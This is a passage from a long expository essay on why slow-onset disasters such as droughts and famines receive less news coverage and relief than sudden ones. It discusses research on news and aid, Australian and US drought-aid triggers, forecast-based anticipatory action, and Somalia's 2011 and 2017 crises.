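In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg examined whether these two storms fit a general pattern. They studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, using EM-DAT for data on the disasters and an archive of evening news broadcasts for the coverage. They measured relief by whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance (OFDA) responded, which it could do only after an ambassador or another senior official had declared a disaster. OFDA responded to about 19 percent of the disasters, and the networks covered roughly one in ten.

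Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief, but this doesn't show that coverage caused the relief. Worse disasters attract both journalists and aid, and officials who already plan to help may alert the press. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore needed something that changed coverage but was otherwise unrelated to relief. They used the dates of the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes broadcasts gave to their top three stories. On the day a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson, those stories took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme.

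A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. For news pressure, each extra minute reduced the chance of coverage by 1.63 points and the chance of relief by 1.19 points. If crowded news affects relief only by displacing stories about the disaster, dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of coverage:

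1.19 ÷ 1.63 ≈ 0.73

By this estimate, a news story raises the chance of relief by about 73 percentage points. The same calculation for the Olympics gives about 110 points, which is impossible and shows how imprecise these estimates are. Combining both measures and controlling for severity gives an estimate of 68 points, with a standard error of 25.

That figure applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news when little else is happening. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, because some disasters would receive aid without coverage and many would not receive it even with coverage.

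The causal claim is credible because the timing of earthquakes and storms abroad is unrelated to the Olympics. Deaths and numbers affected were also unrelated to the Olympics or news pressure, after controls for country, year, month and type of disaster. The main objection is that a busy news day might distract officials as well as journalists. However, Eisensee and Strömberg found the same link between the Olympics and relief when they left out the most politically charged Games. Their estimate of the effect of coverage also changed little, though it became less precise, when they dropped the third of disasters with the most competing news each year. Distraction is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect.

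The finding is less certain for slow-onset disasters because the sample included only 326 droughts and 38 food shortages. About three quarters of the sample were floods, storms, earthquakes, landslides, fires and volcanic eruptions.

### How many deaths make the news

Eisensee and Strömberg also estimated how many people would have to die in each type of disaster for it to have the same chance of news coverage. The table gives these numbers relative to one death in a volcanic eruption.

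| Disaster type | Number in sample | Share in the news | Deaths for equal coverage | Share receiving OFDA relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 102 | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 559 | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Storm | 1,175 | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 1,675 | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Drought | 326 | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 38 | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The paper's introduction rounds the last ratio to 40,000 and presents it as the figure for drought, but in the detailed results that ratio is for food shortages, and the ratio for drought is much lower.

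The networks covered droughts and food shortages far less often than earthquakes, even after Eisensee and Strömberg controlled for deaths, people affected, country and date. The exact ratios are much less reliable than this general pattern. The networks covered three percent of the 38 food shortages, or about one, so the ratio for food shortages depends on a single case. The method also magnifies small errors. The difference in coverage between earthquakes and food shortages implies a ratio of about 17,000 to 1, but a difference one standard error smaller would imply about 3,300 to 1, and one standard error larger would imply about 90,000 to 1.

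The study's method of counting stories also put slow crises at a disadvantage. A story counted only if it aired between two days before a disaster's recorded start and 40 days after it, but most coverage of a famine could come months later. The search terms for food shortages were "food shortage" and "famine", so a story that used "hunger" or "starvation" instead would not have counted.

The ratios also measure news coverage, not relief. Droughts received OFDA relief more often than earthquakes despite the lack of coverage, possibly because the droughts in the sample were deadlier, with an average of 18,657 recorded deaths compared with 1,522 for earthquakes. The higher frequency of relief also doesn't show that the relief was adequate. For almost the whole period, a declaration initially released no more than $25,000, and a disaster that received only that amount counted the same as one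 that led to a large operation.

Eisensee and Strömberg found famines to be among the least newsworthy natural disasters. They contrast this with the economist Amartya Sen's 1984 argument that the media draw relief towards famines and away from everyday hunger because famines are more dramatic. Both claims could be true, since a famine may be less newsworthy than an earthquake but more newsworthy than malnutrition that continues every year.

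### Later evidence on coverage and donations

The 2007 estimates come from an era of half-hour evening broadcasts, but researchers still cite them. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events Such as Disasters* (2025), for example, repeats the finding that a disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get equal US coverage.

Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, compared how often 466 news sources in 123 countries mentioned a foreign country before and after each of 3,769 disasters. Coverage rose by 7.4 percent after earthquakes, 2.9 percent after technological disasters such as transport accidents, 2.1 percent after wildfires and 1.3 percent after storms. They found no robust increase for floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

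This confirms that earthquakes get more attention, and it suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to American television. But Fetzer and Garg measured coverage only in the three days after a disaster's start date, or seven days in a wider check. A drought's start date is often arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect a burst of stories in that week. The result for floods is more informative, because a flood usually does visible damage within days. A newer account of the research, from the University of Bonn (2026), covers more than 2,600 disasters and again reports that the media favour sudden catastrophes.

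Interviews with aid officials support the link between coverage and government money. Scott (2022), in *New research shows how news coverage influences countries' emergency aid budgets* (Nieman Lab), reports that sudden, intense coverage sometimes increased aid whether or not the crisis merited it, because officials had little time to prepare a defence for doing nothing. He adds that officials cared most about national news outlets because their politicians did. A slow crisis seldom puts officials under such pressure on any given day.

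Private donors seem to respond to coverage as well. *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* quoted an estimate that one more 700-word story in *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal* raises donations by 18.2 percent of the daily average. Sudden disasters can also get little attention. The same article reports that the writer Stephen Dubner expected Americans to give little after a cyclone in Myanmar and an earthquake in China, partly because presidential campaigns were crowding out other news.

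Donors may also respond to the number of deaths more than to the number of people in need. Randy Strash of the charity World Vision told Devex that donors use deaths "as a barometer", and that floods in Pakistan lacked shock value because they built up over three weeks. His explanation is plausible, but the effect of a disaster's speed cannot be separated from the effects of its death toll and location by looking at a single case. The Center for Disaster Philanthropy's *Understanding philanthropy's support for flood and drought* found that giving did not match the hazards that affected the most people, but that the evidence on slow and sudden disasters was inconclusive.

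### What voters reward

Elections give politicians another reason to wait for visible damage. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 US counties in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per resident, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the county's vote, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

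Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, not relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris. This may partly explain why they did not reward preparedness spending, nearly all of which paid for collective projects such as flood control.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage over the next four-year election cycle by 0.105 percent, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar spent therefore saved about $7.37 in that cycle. They put the total value of a dollar of preparedness spending at about $15 when they included savings in later cycles, assuming 4 percent annual interest and 6 percent annual depreciation.

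The estimate's standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the savings in one cycle. The estimate is also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less if governments had already funded the most urgent projects. Even so, the federal government was spending about $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness, so it could probably have spent much more on preparedness before additional spending stopped producing savings.

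The study compares spending before damage with spending after it, not slow hazards with sudden ones. Its relief category included payments to livestock farmers in drought areas, so politicians may win votes by responding to a slow hazard if they pay people directly. Politicians have less to gain from deepening a town's well before it runs dry or moving a village before the river reaches it.

A sudden disaster can make voters care about gradual deterioration elsewhere. Experts had called California's weak levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Such concern may not last. In New Orleans, 30 percent of residents named flood protection as one of their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, but only 2 percent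 of voters ranked it first in mid-2008. The two figures are not strictly comparable.

Later research gives reason to doubt that voters simply don't want preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that attributed opposition to a lack of information rather than inexperience with disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief based on work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because people can favour preparedness when asked and still not notice, or vote on, what the government has spent on it.

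### Three explanations for underfunded slow crises

The first explanation is that slow crises get too little coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg provide good evidence that coverage affects relief for borderline disasters, but most of that evidence comes from sudden disasters. Researchers could repeat their study for slow crises, dating each crisis from when the UN or a government appeals for money instead of from when the drought began. If coverage is the main obstacle, appeals that coincide with the Olympics or other major news should raise less money than similar appeals at quieter times.

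Another explanation is that slow crises fail to meet a formal trigger. OFDA's rules are useful evidence because they required no single event, dates or damage threshold. Officials had to find that the community could not cope, that its representatives wanted help, and that responding was in the US interest. Droughts received relief fairly often under these rules but seldom lead to a declaration under the Stafford Act. The two systems serve very different places, so this comparison is only suggestive.

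Even a flexible trigger may depend on a government asking for help. In *No relief*, Grossman (2024) argues that leaders may avoid seeking drought aid because it would make them look incompetent to powerful donors. If so, removing the requirement for a specific event would not be enough. India's decision to add heatwaves to its national disaster list could help test whether the lack of a trigger had limited relief. Some states had already recognized heatwaves locally, so researchers could compare relief in those states with relief in the others before and after the change. If relief rose mainly in the other states, while news coverage and temperatures changed similarly in both groups, the lack of a trigger was probably an obstacle.

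Finally, donors may doubt that aid will work, because a hunger crisis that has lasted for years can look like a problem that money has already failed to solve. Future of Good's *'Horrific' hunger crisis in Somalia being overlooked by Canadian donors* reports that the complexity of long crises can discourage giving, but it could do so for reasons other than doubt about aid. A charity could test the role of doubt by randomly assigning donors to receive an appeal with evidence of what earlier aid achieved or one of the same length without it. If doubt is the obstacle, the evidence should increase donations even though both groups have heard equally about the crisis.

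These explanations can overlap. In Eisensee and Strömberg's study, news coverage affected relief by making officials more likely to declare a disaster, so the effect depended on officials having discretion. Coverage would have less influence on the first payment if a fund paid automatically on a drought forecast. If later relief for similar crises still varied with what else was in the news, coverage would matter even if the automatic payments worked.

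## Drought policy before and without a declaration

Governments can deal with a drought without waiting for a disaster declaration. They can prepare between droughts, support farm families in hardship, whatever the cause, or pay out when a drought index crosses a set level. Australia and the United States have tried versions of all three, partly because waiting for a crisis had worked badly.

### The hydro-illogical cycle

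Donald Wilhite, who founded the National Drought Mitigation Center at the University of Nebraska, calls the usual pattern in drought policy the "hydro-illogical cycle". He included a diagram of it in the *National Drought Management Policy Guidelines* (2014), which he wrote for the World Meteorological Organization and the Global Water Partnership, an international network.

The cycle starts with rain, which leads to apathy. While reservoirs are full, a town puts off repairing its leaking pipes and ranchers see little reason to store extra hay. Awareness comes only weeks or months after a drought begins, perhaps when pastures turn brown. It grows into concern as water levels in wells drop, and into panic when the town is about to run out of water. By then it is too late to build a reservoir, so the government sends money, feed or water. Eventually it rains, and people lose interest again.

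Relief does little to prepare people for the next drought, because recipients don't usually have to change how they manage land or water. In many dry regions, the next drought begins before people have recovered from the last one. Ranchers who stored enough feed may not qualify for relief, since their losses are smaller. Relief can also arrive weeks or months late.

Whether relief makes people more vulnerable is less certain. Wilhite, Sivakumar and Pulwarty (2014) write in *Managing drought risk in a changing climate* that research has shown it does, but Wilhite writes in *Drought Risk Reduction* only that it could, by encouraging people to carry on as before. The weaker claim is safer, because relief can also keep a family from having to sell the animals it needs to recover.

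The cycle also oversimplifies what governments do. Texas became complacent during two cool, wet decades, but a drought in 1996 led to a law that changed its water planning, according to the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *All droughts are not created equal*. In 2013, legislators added a way to fund new water projects. The foundation considers Texas better prepared for an ordinary drought than it was in the 1990s but less prepared for one as bad as the worst on record. Panic can therefore produce lasting reforms, though they may not keep up with the risk.

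### The three pillars

WMO and the Global Water Partnership launched the Integrated Drought Management Programme (IDMP) in 2013 to help countries prepare earlier for drought. The programme organizes drought policy into three "pillars", which it still uses in its *IDMP Implementation Plan 2026 2028* (2026).

One pillar is monitoring and early warning. Officials need to track soil moisture, streams, snow and groundwater as well as rainfall, because a reservoir or aquifer can stay low long after the rain returns. They also have to judge these measures against what is normal for the place, which is difficult. Wilhite and colleagues describe a map of northeast Brazil that showed some areas in drought between 81 and 100 percent of the time. They object that a drought is a temporary departure from normal, so an area that is always dry is arid rather than in drought.

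Another pillar is the assessment of impacts and vulnerability. The Integrated Drought Management Programme's *Three Pillars of Integrated Drought Management* (2021) explains that an impact assessment covers what a drought has done or is likely to do, while a vulnerability assessment looks for the root causes. If a town runs out of water, the shortage is the impact, and the cause may be that its population doubled and nobody expanded the supply. Researchers can also learn from people who cope well. In the driest parts of Kenya and Uganda, a UN project found households that had got through droughts without humanitarian aid, largely because secondary or higher education had given them more ways to earn a living.

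The remaining pillar covers mitigation, preparedness and response. In drought policy, mitigation means acting before a drought to reduce its harm, for example by connecting neighbouring towns' water supplies or recycling water. Governments still provide relief in a severe drought, but they should plan it beforehand, and it should not discourage people from preparing.

Mexico tried this approach after repeated droughts between 2010 and 2013. Its water commission drew up 26 programmes, one for each river basin council, and planned to implement, evaluate and then revise them over six years. By 2014, 47 of the 50 US states also had drought plans, but Wilhite and colleagues counted only 11 that increasingly emphasised mitigation. Most of the others mainly covered response, and many states had begun by planning how to request federal aid.

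The three pillars are sensible tasks, but a government could complete them all and still do nothing when a drought begins. Wilhite's proposal is more demanding because it links monitoring to actions that officials have chosen in advance. Without that link, a better warning system may only provide more detail about the drought without leading to action.

### Australia's exception for rare droughts

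Australia began treating drought as a natural disaster in the 1970s and stopped in 1989. A review had found that drought aid was poorly targeted, distorted farm input prices and discouraged farmers from preparing, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Review of the Australian Government Drought Response, Resilience and Preparedness Plan* (2023).

Under a new national policy in 1992, farmers were supposed to become self-reliant, but the policy made an exception for rare and severe events that "even the most prudent farmer" could not manage. In these "exceptional circumstances", farmers in a declared area could apply for income support and interest subsidies. An event qualified only if it occurred no more than once in 20 to 25 years on average. Although the government had removed drought from disaster relief, this support again depended on whether an event met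 a set threshold.

Drought declarations, meant for exceptional events, soon became common in some places. By 2008 some areas had been under a declaration for 13 of the previous 16 years, according to the terms of reference for the Productivity Commission's *Government Drought Support* (2009), an inquiry by the government's independent economic adviser. If qualifying droughts lasted a year each and came once every 20 years, an area would average less than one declared year in 16. The rule limited how often a qualifying drought could occur but not how long it could last, so a very long drought could still meet it. But a farmer who expects to be in a declared area four years out of five has little reason to plan for being without aid.

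In 2007–08, about 33,000 farms, or 23 percent of the total, received more than A$1 billion in drought assistance, an average of over A$30,000 each. Yet more than 70 percent of farms in declared areas had managed without help, according to Government News' *Commission recommends end to drought payments*. Farmers also resented the "lines on maps" that decided who could apply, because when a boundary ran between two farms in the same drought, only one could get support.

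The Productivity Commission recommended income support for all farm households in hardship, "regardless of cause or location". Under this approach, officials assess whether a family has enough to live on instead of whether a drought is exceptional, so they do not need to determine the drought's dates or boundaries. Earlier reviews had made similar recommendations without success. This time the government let the last declarations lapse on 30 April 2012, and it has not used the declaration system since.

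Farm families can now receive the Farm Household Allowance for up to four years in every ten, according to Agriculture Victoria's *Commonwealth assistance programs*. They can also get financial counselling and low-interest loans. One loan is for businesses that have already managed through at least 24 months of drought, so a time window has returned for that loan alone. The government's Future Drought Fund, which helps people prepare, is to spend A$519.1 million over eight years, or about A$65 million a year. Drought aid averaged more than A$640 million a year between 2001–02 and 2007–08, based on the total in Malcolm and Larson (2010). The comparison leaves out other spending on preparation, but the difference is large.

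Australia continued to improvise drought aid after it ended declarations. During a later drought, the government added cash grants to the household allowance, according to Government Career's *Report finds drought waste*. In its 2023 review, the agriculture department found that farmers and other groups most wanted to know what to expect, and it recommended explaining how the government would decide on extra support. Australia had shown that it could support farm families without a declaration, but it had not decided in advance what it would do in a severe drought.

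### The moral-hazard argument and the farmers' reply

The economic case against drought relief is that it can make preparation a bad investment. Suppose hay costs $100 a tonne in a wet year and $250 in a drought, and storing it costs $40 a tonne. A farmer who buys hay early and stores it spends $140 a tonne, saving $110 when drought comes. But if the government then pays half the price of drought hay, a farmer who waited spends $125 a tonne, $15 less than the one who stored it.

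The Productivity Commission found that subsidies for interest and for transporting fodder and livestock were ineffective and likely to encourage poor management. A later review, quoted by Government Career, called the expectation of support "implicit insurance" for which farmers paid no premium. It warned that such support could also make farmers slower to reduce their herds in a drought, which can leave the land overgrazed.

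Farmers have a good reply, and the 1992 policy had already accepted part of it. A careful farmer might store enough hay for one dry year, or even two, but hardly for seven, and savings run out as well. The farms that coped without aid may have been better managed, but they may also have had better soil, less debt or a little more rain, so their success doesn't prove that the others were careless.

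The other part of the reply concerns people who don't farm. Wilsmore's *Submission Productivity Commission Draft Inquiry Report into Government Drought Support*, the National Farmers' Federation's response to the inquiry, includes an early section headed "Community public good". The agriculture department's 2022 consultation gives some support to that idea. People told the department that drought also hurts contractors, shops and freight companies, and that towns lose services and skills they need to recover.

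This reply justifies helping people through a long drought, but not every form of help. By late 2008 the National Farmers' Federation had dropped its support for the exceptional circumstances system and asked instead for grants and loans to help farmers adapt. By then the federation and the Productivity Commission disagreed less about the old declarations than about how much should replace them. The federation's current *National Drought Policy* would keep the household allowance, tax concessions and Farm Management Deposits, which are accounts where farmers can set aside income from good years. The Productivity Commission thought these deposits had encouraged saving, although some farmers used them mainly to manage tax.

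### How the US Drought Monitor triggers aid

Droughts seldom lead to a declaration under the Stafford Act, but the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has a separate system for farmers. It relies on the US Drought Monitor, a weekly map that USDA, the National Drought Mitigation Center and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration have produced since 1999. The map combines many measures of dryness and places each area in one of five classes: D0 (abnormally dry), D1 (moderate drought), D2 (severe drought), D3 (extreme drought) or D4 (exceptional drought).

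Before July 2012, a governor or tribal council had to request a farm disaster designation, and the request then passed through several county, state and national offices. The Farm Service Agency's *Disaster Designation Process* (2012) made designation nearly automatic for drought. A county now qualifies once the U.S. Drought Monitor map has shown any part of it in D2 for eight consecutive weeks during the growing season, or in D3 or D4 for any length of time. Officials only have to identify the county from the map and prepare the notice. On the first day of the new process, USDA designated 1,016 counties in 26 states. Farmers in a designated county can apply for low-interest emergency loans.

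The Livestock Forage Disaster Program uses the same map to award grants to ranchers who lose grazing. The number of monthly payments rises in steps with the severity and length of the drought. Congress changed these steps in a law signed on 4 July 2025, and USDA applied the changes from 1 January 2026. The table shows the total number of monthly payments under the earlier steps, as listed in the U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Monitor Triggers*.

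| Worst drought in the county during the grazing period | 2008 rules | 2014 rules | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2 for 4 consecutive weeks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D2 for 7 of 8 weeks | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D2 for 8 consecutive weeks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D3 at any time | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| D3 for 4 weeks | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D4 at any time | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D4 for 4 weeks | 3 | 5 | 5 |

USDA did not announce the new forage rules until July 2026 (Zajkowski, *Safety Net Programs Expand for Drought*, 2026). In May, it still used the eight-week test for emergency loans (Oklahoma Farm Report, *USDA Designates Multiple States as Natural Disaster Areas Due to Severe Drought*, 2026). A rancher could therefore qualify for a grant after four weeks of D2 but have to wait another four weeks for a loan.

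### One county in Texas

According to the Farm Service Agency, USDA designated several Texas counties, including Archer County in the north, for a drought "occurring September 17, 2024, and continuing". Newtok had also used the words "and continuing" in its request, which FEMA refused because it could not identify an incident. USDA could accept an open-ended drought because the county had already qualified based on the map. September 17 was a Tuesday, the day each map's data end, so the starting date probably came from the map too. Less was at stake than in Newtok, since the designation offered farmers loans rather than grants.

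Suppose D2 reaches Archer County again at the start of a grazing season. A rancher there has 125 cows on land that normally supports 100, and feed costs $80 a cow per month. According to the U.S. Drought Monitor, the program bases its monthly payment on 60 percent of the cost of feeding either the herd or the number of animals the land can normally carry, whichever is lower. Feeding the herd costs $10,000 a month and feeding 100 cows costs $8,000, so one monthly payment is $4,800.

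After four weeks of D2, the rancher qualifies for $4,800. After seven weeks the total rises to $9,600, and after eight the county also qualifies for emergency loans. If part of the county enters D3 in week ten, the total rises to $14,400, and after four weeks of D3 it reaches $19,200. Four weeks of D4 would bring it to $24,000. Under the 2014 rules, the rancher would have qualified for nothing until week eight, when the total would have been $4,800, rising to $14,400 two weeks later. If heavy rain had ended the drought in week six, the rancher would have received nothing under the old rules and $4,800 under the new ones.

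The trigger is automatic, but according to Texas A&M AgriLife, a rancher must have lost grazing and must apply by 1 March of the following year to receive payment.

### Errors at the boundaries

An automatic trigger needs a cutoff, and the US system mostly errs by including too many people. When USDA proposed the 2012 rule, some commenters objected that drought in one corner of a county would qualify the whole county. One suggested that local officials check whether the drought map matched conditions in the rest of the county.

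The Farm Service Agency kept the rule, arguing that farmers without losses would seldom meet the other conditions for aid and that mapping smaller areas would be slow and uncertain. This reasoning works well for emergency loans, which require proof of a loss connected to the disaster. Farmers in neighbouring counties are also eligible for these loans, so the cutoff at the boundary is less sharp than the one that had angered Australian farmers.

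This answer is weaker for forage payments. A rancher must have lost some grazing to qualify, but the payment depends on feed costs and the county's drought class rather than on how much grass the ranch lost. Two similar ranches in the same county can therefore receive the same payment even if only one had several good showers. A rancher a few miles away, in a county that stayed at D1, receives nothing even if the pasture is just as dry. Both are forms of basis risk, and more accurate drought classes would not remove them, because the map is at best accurate for an area and the payment goes to a single ranch.

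Small judgments near a class boundary can also change payments by large amounts. In the example, one week of D3 in part of the county pays the rancher an extra $4,800. If 200 similar ranches qualified, that week would cost the government $960,000. This gives ranchers a reason to press for a more severe rating. The 2026 rules reduce one of the largest jumps. Ranchers used to go from one payment to three when D3 arrived, or from none to three if it arrived before the eighth week. Now they go from two to three.

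### Whether automatic aid rewards preparation

Unlike ordinary relief, the forage program doesn't cancel the benefit of storing hay, because its payment doesn't depend on whether the rancher has run out. At the hay prices given earlier, a rancher who stored hay still saves $110 a tonne in the drought and receives the same forage payment as one who didn't.

The effect on herd size is mixed. Payments are limited by the land's normal capacity, so the rancher with 125 cows gets no more than a neighbour with the same land and 100. However, a cautious rancher who keeps 70 cows so that the grass will last through a dry year gets $3,360 per payment instead of $4,800. The lower payment is reasonable as compensation because a smaller herd needs less feed, but the program still gives less money to a rancher who prepared this way.

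Over time, the expectation of payment could matter more than the formula. Ranchers pay no premium for the program, so the Australian objection to free insurance applies here too. Frequent payments could also keep people grazing land that is too dry to support a herd without the payments. Researchers could use the 2026 rules to test whether the new payments replace preparation. They could compare changes in hay stocks and herd sizes in counties that often have four to seven weeks of D2, where ranchers have just become eligible, with changes in counties that seldom reach D2. If the payments do replace preparation, hay stocks should fall or herds should grow in the newly eligible counties, relative to the others.

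The automatic program has not replaced special aid either. Congress ordered further payments for grazing losses in 2023 and 2024, and USDA provided $1 billion, as AgWeb's *USDA to Provide $1 Billion to Livestock Producers Impacted by Drought* reports. USDA paid ranchers automatically if it had already approved their forage applications, so the existing trigger sped up the extra aid. These payments may also have led ranchers to expect more aid than the rules provide.

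## Forecast triggers and anticipatory action for slow crises

The US forage program pays ranchers after a drought appears on the map. Aid agencies have been trying to pay earlier, when forecasters expect a drought and much of the harm is still avoidable. They call this anticipatory action, which UNDRR (2025) defines as "acting ahead of a predicted hazardous event" to reduce its effects on people before they fully unfold. The German Red Cross uses an almost identical inter-agency definition from 2024.

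Anticipatory action has three parts, which OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Somalia* calls the model, the delivery and the money. The model is a forecast with a trigger. The delivery is a plan agencies write in advance, and the money is funding that donors commit before anyone knows whether the trigger will be met. In Somalia, the drought plan includes treating livestock, repairing wells, feeding young children and giving families cash. OCHA's planners chose only work that agencies could do after the trigger is met and before needs peak.

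### When a forecast justifies spending

Forecasts are uncertain, so an agency that acts early will sometimes spend money on a crisis that never comes. If acting early costs C and would avoid a loss of L in a crisis that has probability p, it gains p × L − C on average. The agency should therefore act when p is greater than C ÷ L.

If early action costs an agency $2 million and would avoid $10 million of losses in a crisis, the agency should act whenever the probability of a crisis is above 20 percent. At 25 percent, the average gain is 0.25 × $10 million − $2 million, or $0.5 million. Over four such forecasts, the agency would expect to spend $8 million and avoid $10 million of losses, although on average a crisis would follow only one of the four activations. An auditor who looked at just one of the other three would probably call it a waste.

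L includes only the avoidable loss. If later relief would have saved a net $5 million of the $10 million, early action saves only another $5 million, and the threshold rises to 40 percent. But a repaired well is useful even in a wet year. If the work is worth $0.5 million whether or not the drought comes, its effective cost is $1.5 million and, with L at $10 million, the threshold falls to 15 percent.

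The rule also depends on accurate forecast probabilities and enough money to act again. If droughts follow only 15 percent of the forecasts that give a 25 percent chance, the agency loses an average of $0.5 million each time it acts on one. A fund with its last $2 million would gain an average of $0.5 million by acting on an accurate 25 percent forecast, but $4 million by saving the money for a 60 percent forecast. A small fund should therefore set its threshold above C ÷ L, unless it expects donors to refill it.

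### Several decisions in one drought

Before a cyclone, an agency has a few days and usually makes one decision. A drought develops over a season. As it does, forecasters become more certain, but fewer of the losses can be avoided. For example, farmers can plant a hardier crop only before the rains. An agency can therefore set several triggers, each for a different set of actions. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, and assumes that each stage avoids different losses.

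| Stage | Chance of a crisis | Action | Cost | Avoidable loss | Act above | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rains | 25% | Hardier seed, well repairs | 0.5 | 3 | 17% | 0.25 |
| Mid-season | 50% | Animal feed and vaccines | 2 | 5 | 40% | 0.5 |
| After a failed harvest | 80% | Cash and child nutrition | 4 | 6 | 67% | 0.8 |

The last stage has the largest average gain, but an agency that waited for it could not avoid the earlier losses. It makes sense to take cheap measures when the probability of a crisis is still low and to wait for better evidence before taking expensive ones. OCHA uses a version of this approach in Somalia. Its activities take two to nine months, and it can release the money in several tranches as the crisis develops.

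Staging is harder when rainy seasons fail in succession. Ethiopia had five poor rainy seasons in a row between October 2020 and June 2022, according to ALNAP, a learning network of aid agencies. In December 2020, earlier than any other donor, the UN's emergency fund provided $20 million, or about $22 a person, to help more than 900,000 people. The drought eventually affected an estimated 17 million people, and families entered each new season with fewer animals and smaller savings. A well-timed plan for one season could still run out of money before most of the harm occurred.

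### Somalia in 2011

In Somalia, forecasters detected the crisis in time, but donors did not respond on a scale that matched it until much later. Drought in 2010 and 2011 led to the worst harvests since the 1992–93 famine. A monitoring unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), funded by the US aid agency, promptly reported the deterioration.

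The UN declared a famine in Somalia on 20 July 2011. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimated that the emergency caused 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them among children under five. By their estimate, deaths rose above the expected number in October 2010, nine months before the declaration. The excess was more than 20,000 a month from May 2011, so the emergency killed over 40,000 people in May and June. Other baseline death rates would lower the total to as little as 143,000, but the rise in deaths would still start by December 2010.

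Staff at Australia's aid programme noticed the danger early in 2011 and secured $3 million in March. DFAT's *The Australian response* recounts that Australia, like most donors, increased its funding substantially only after famine was declared in Somalia. Large relief programmes started later still. The declaration gave donors a date and a name for a crisis that had been growing for months. In UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013), Philippe Lazzarini, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, acknowledged that "we could have done more before famine was declared".

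Earlier funding would not have saved everyone, because fighting and restrictions on relief agencies kept aid from much of the affected population, and those obstacles would have existed in January too.

### What a famine declaration confirms

The UN based its declaration on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a common scale for rating hunger. It runs from Phase 1, where most people can feed themselves, through stress (2), crisis (3) and emergency (4) to famine (5). Analysts generally classify an area as Phase 5 when at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day.

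The death threshold means that a confirmed famine has already killed many people. In a district of 100,000, it amounts to 20 deaths a day. Surveyors in Somalia asked households about the previous three months, so a survey that found this rate would imply about 1,800 deaths in the district over that period. The normal rate of 0.5 per 10,000 a day would account for 450 of them, so 1,350 more people than normal would have died before the analysts received their evidence.

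Requiring all three famine conditions adds to the delay. In July 2011, malnutrition had passed the famine threshold in 11 of the 16 populations surveyed in southern Somalia, but the death rate had passed its threshold in only five. Among the farmers and herders of the Bay region, the death rate crossed the threshold only in August, after about doubling from 1.10 per 10,000 a day in the July survey to 2.17.

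The threshold for declaring a famine should stay high, for good reason. If analysts called every severe food crisis a famine, the word would lose its force, and governments that dislike the label would find it easier to dispute. IPC Phases 3 and 4 give donors ample grounds to act before a famine is confirmed. In 2011, donors mistakenly treated that confirmation as the trigger for large-scale aid.

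IPC analysts also publish projections of what is likely to happen in the coming months, which can serve as triggers. A September 2026 report warned that displaced people around the Somali city of Baidoa could face famine if El Niño brought severe floods. By November the worst case had not happened, and the analysts withdrew the warning (IPC, *Somalia*, 2026). But the displaced people were still in Phase 4, so a donor who had sent food in September would not have wasted it.

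### Somalia after the famine

In late 2016, forecasters again warned of famine in Somalia if the drought continued. Donors, the government and aid agencies moved sooner than they had in 2011. The UK alone gave £170 million in 2017, and its early funding encouraged other donors, according to a review for DFID, then the British aid department. In total, donors provided nearly $1.3 billion for famine prevention, and aid reached over three million people a month. Clayton, Ibrahim and Yusuf (2019), in *The 2017 pre-famine response in Somalia*, found the response much better organised than in 2011 but still late, since agencies should have changed their programmes at scale during 2016.

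No famine followed. In *Retrospective estimation of mortality in Somalia, 2014-2018*, Warsame, Frison and colleagues (2020) estimate that there were 44,700 excess deaths in 2017 and 2018, about a sixth of the estimate for the earlier crisis. The droughts, the fighting and agencies' access to people also differed between the two crises, so early funding may not explain all of the difference in deaths. The estimate is also uncertain, rising to 163,800 under the most pessimistic assumptions.

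Checchi and Robinson offer some more direct evidence that aid mattered. They modelled death rates from 205 surveys, using the presence of the World Food Programme as a measure of aid. Death rates were especially high where a day's wage bought little food and the agency was absent, higher than the two effects added together would predict. This is a correlation, and it may reflect the absence of aid agencies from the most dangerous places, although the model also included armed conflict.

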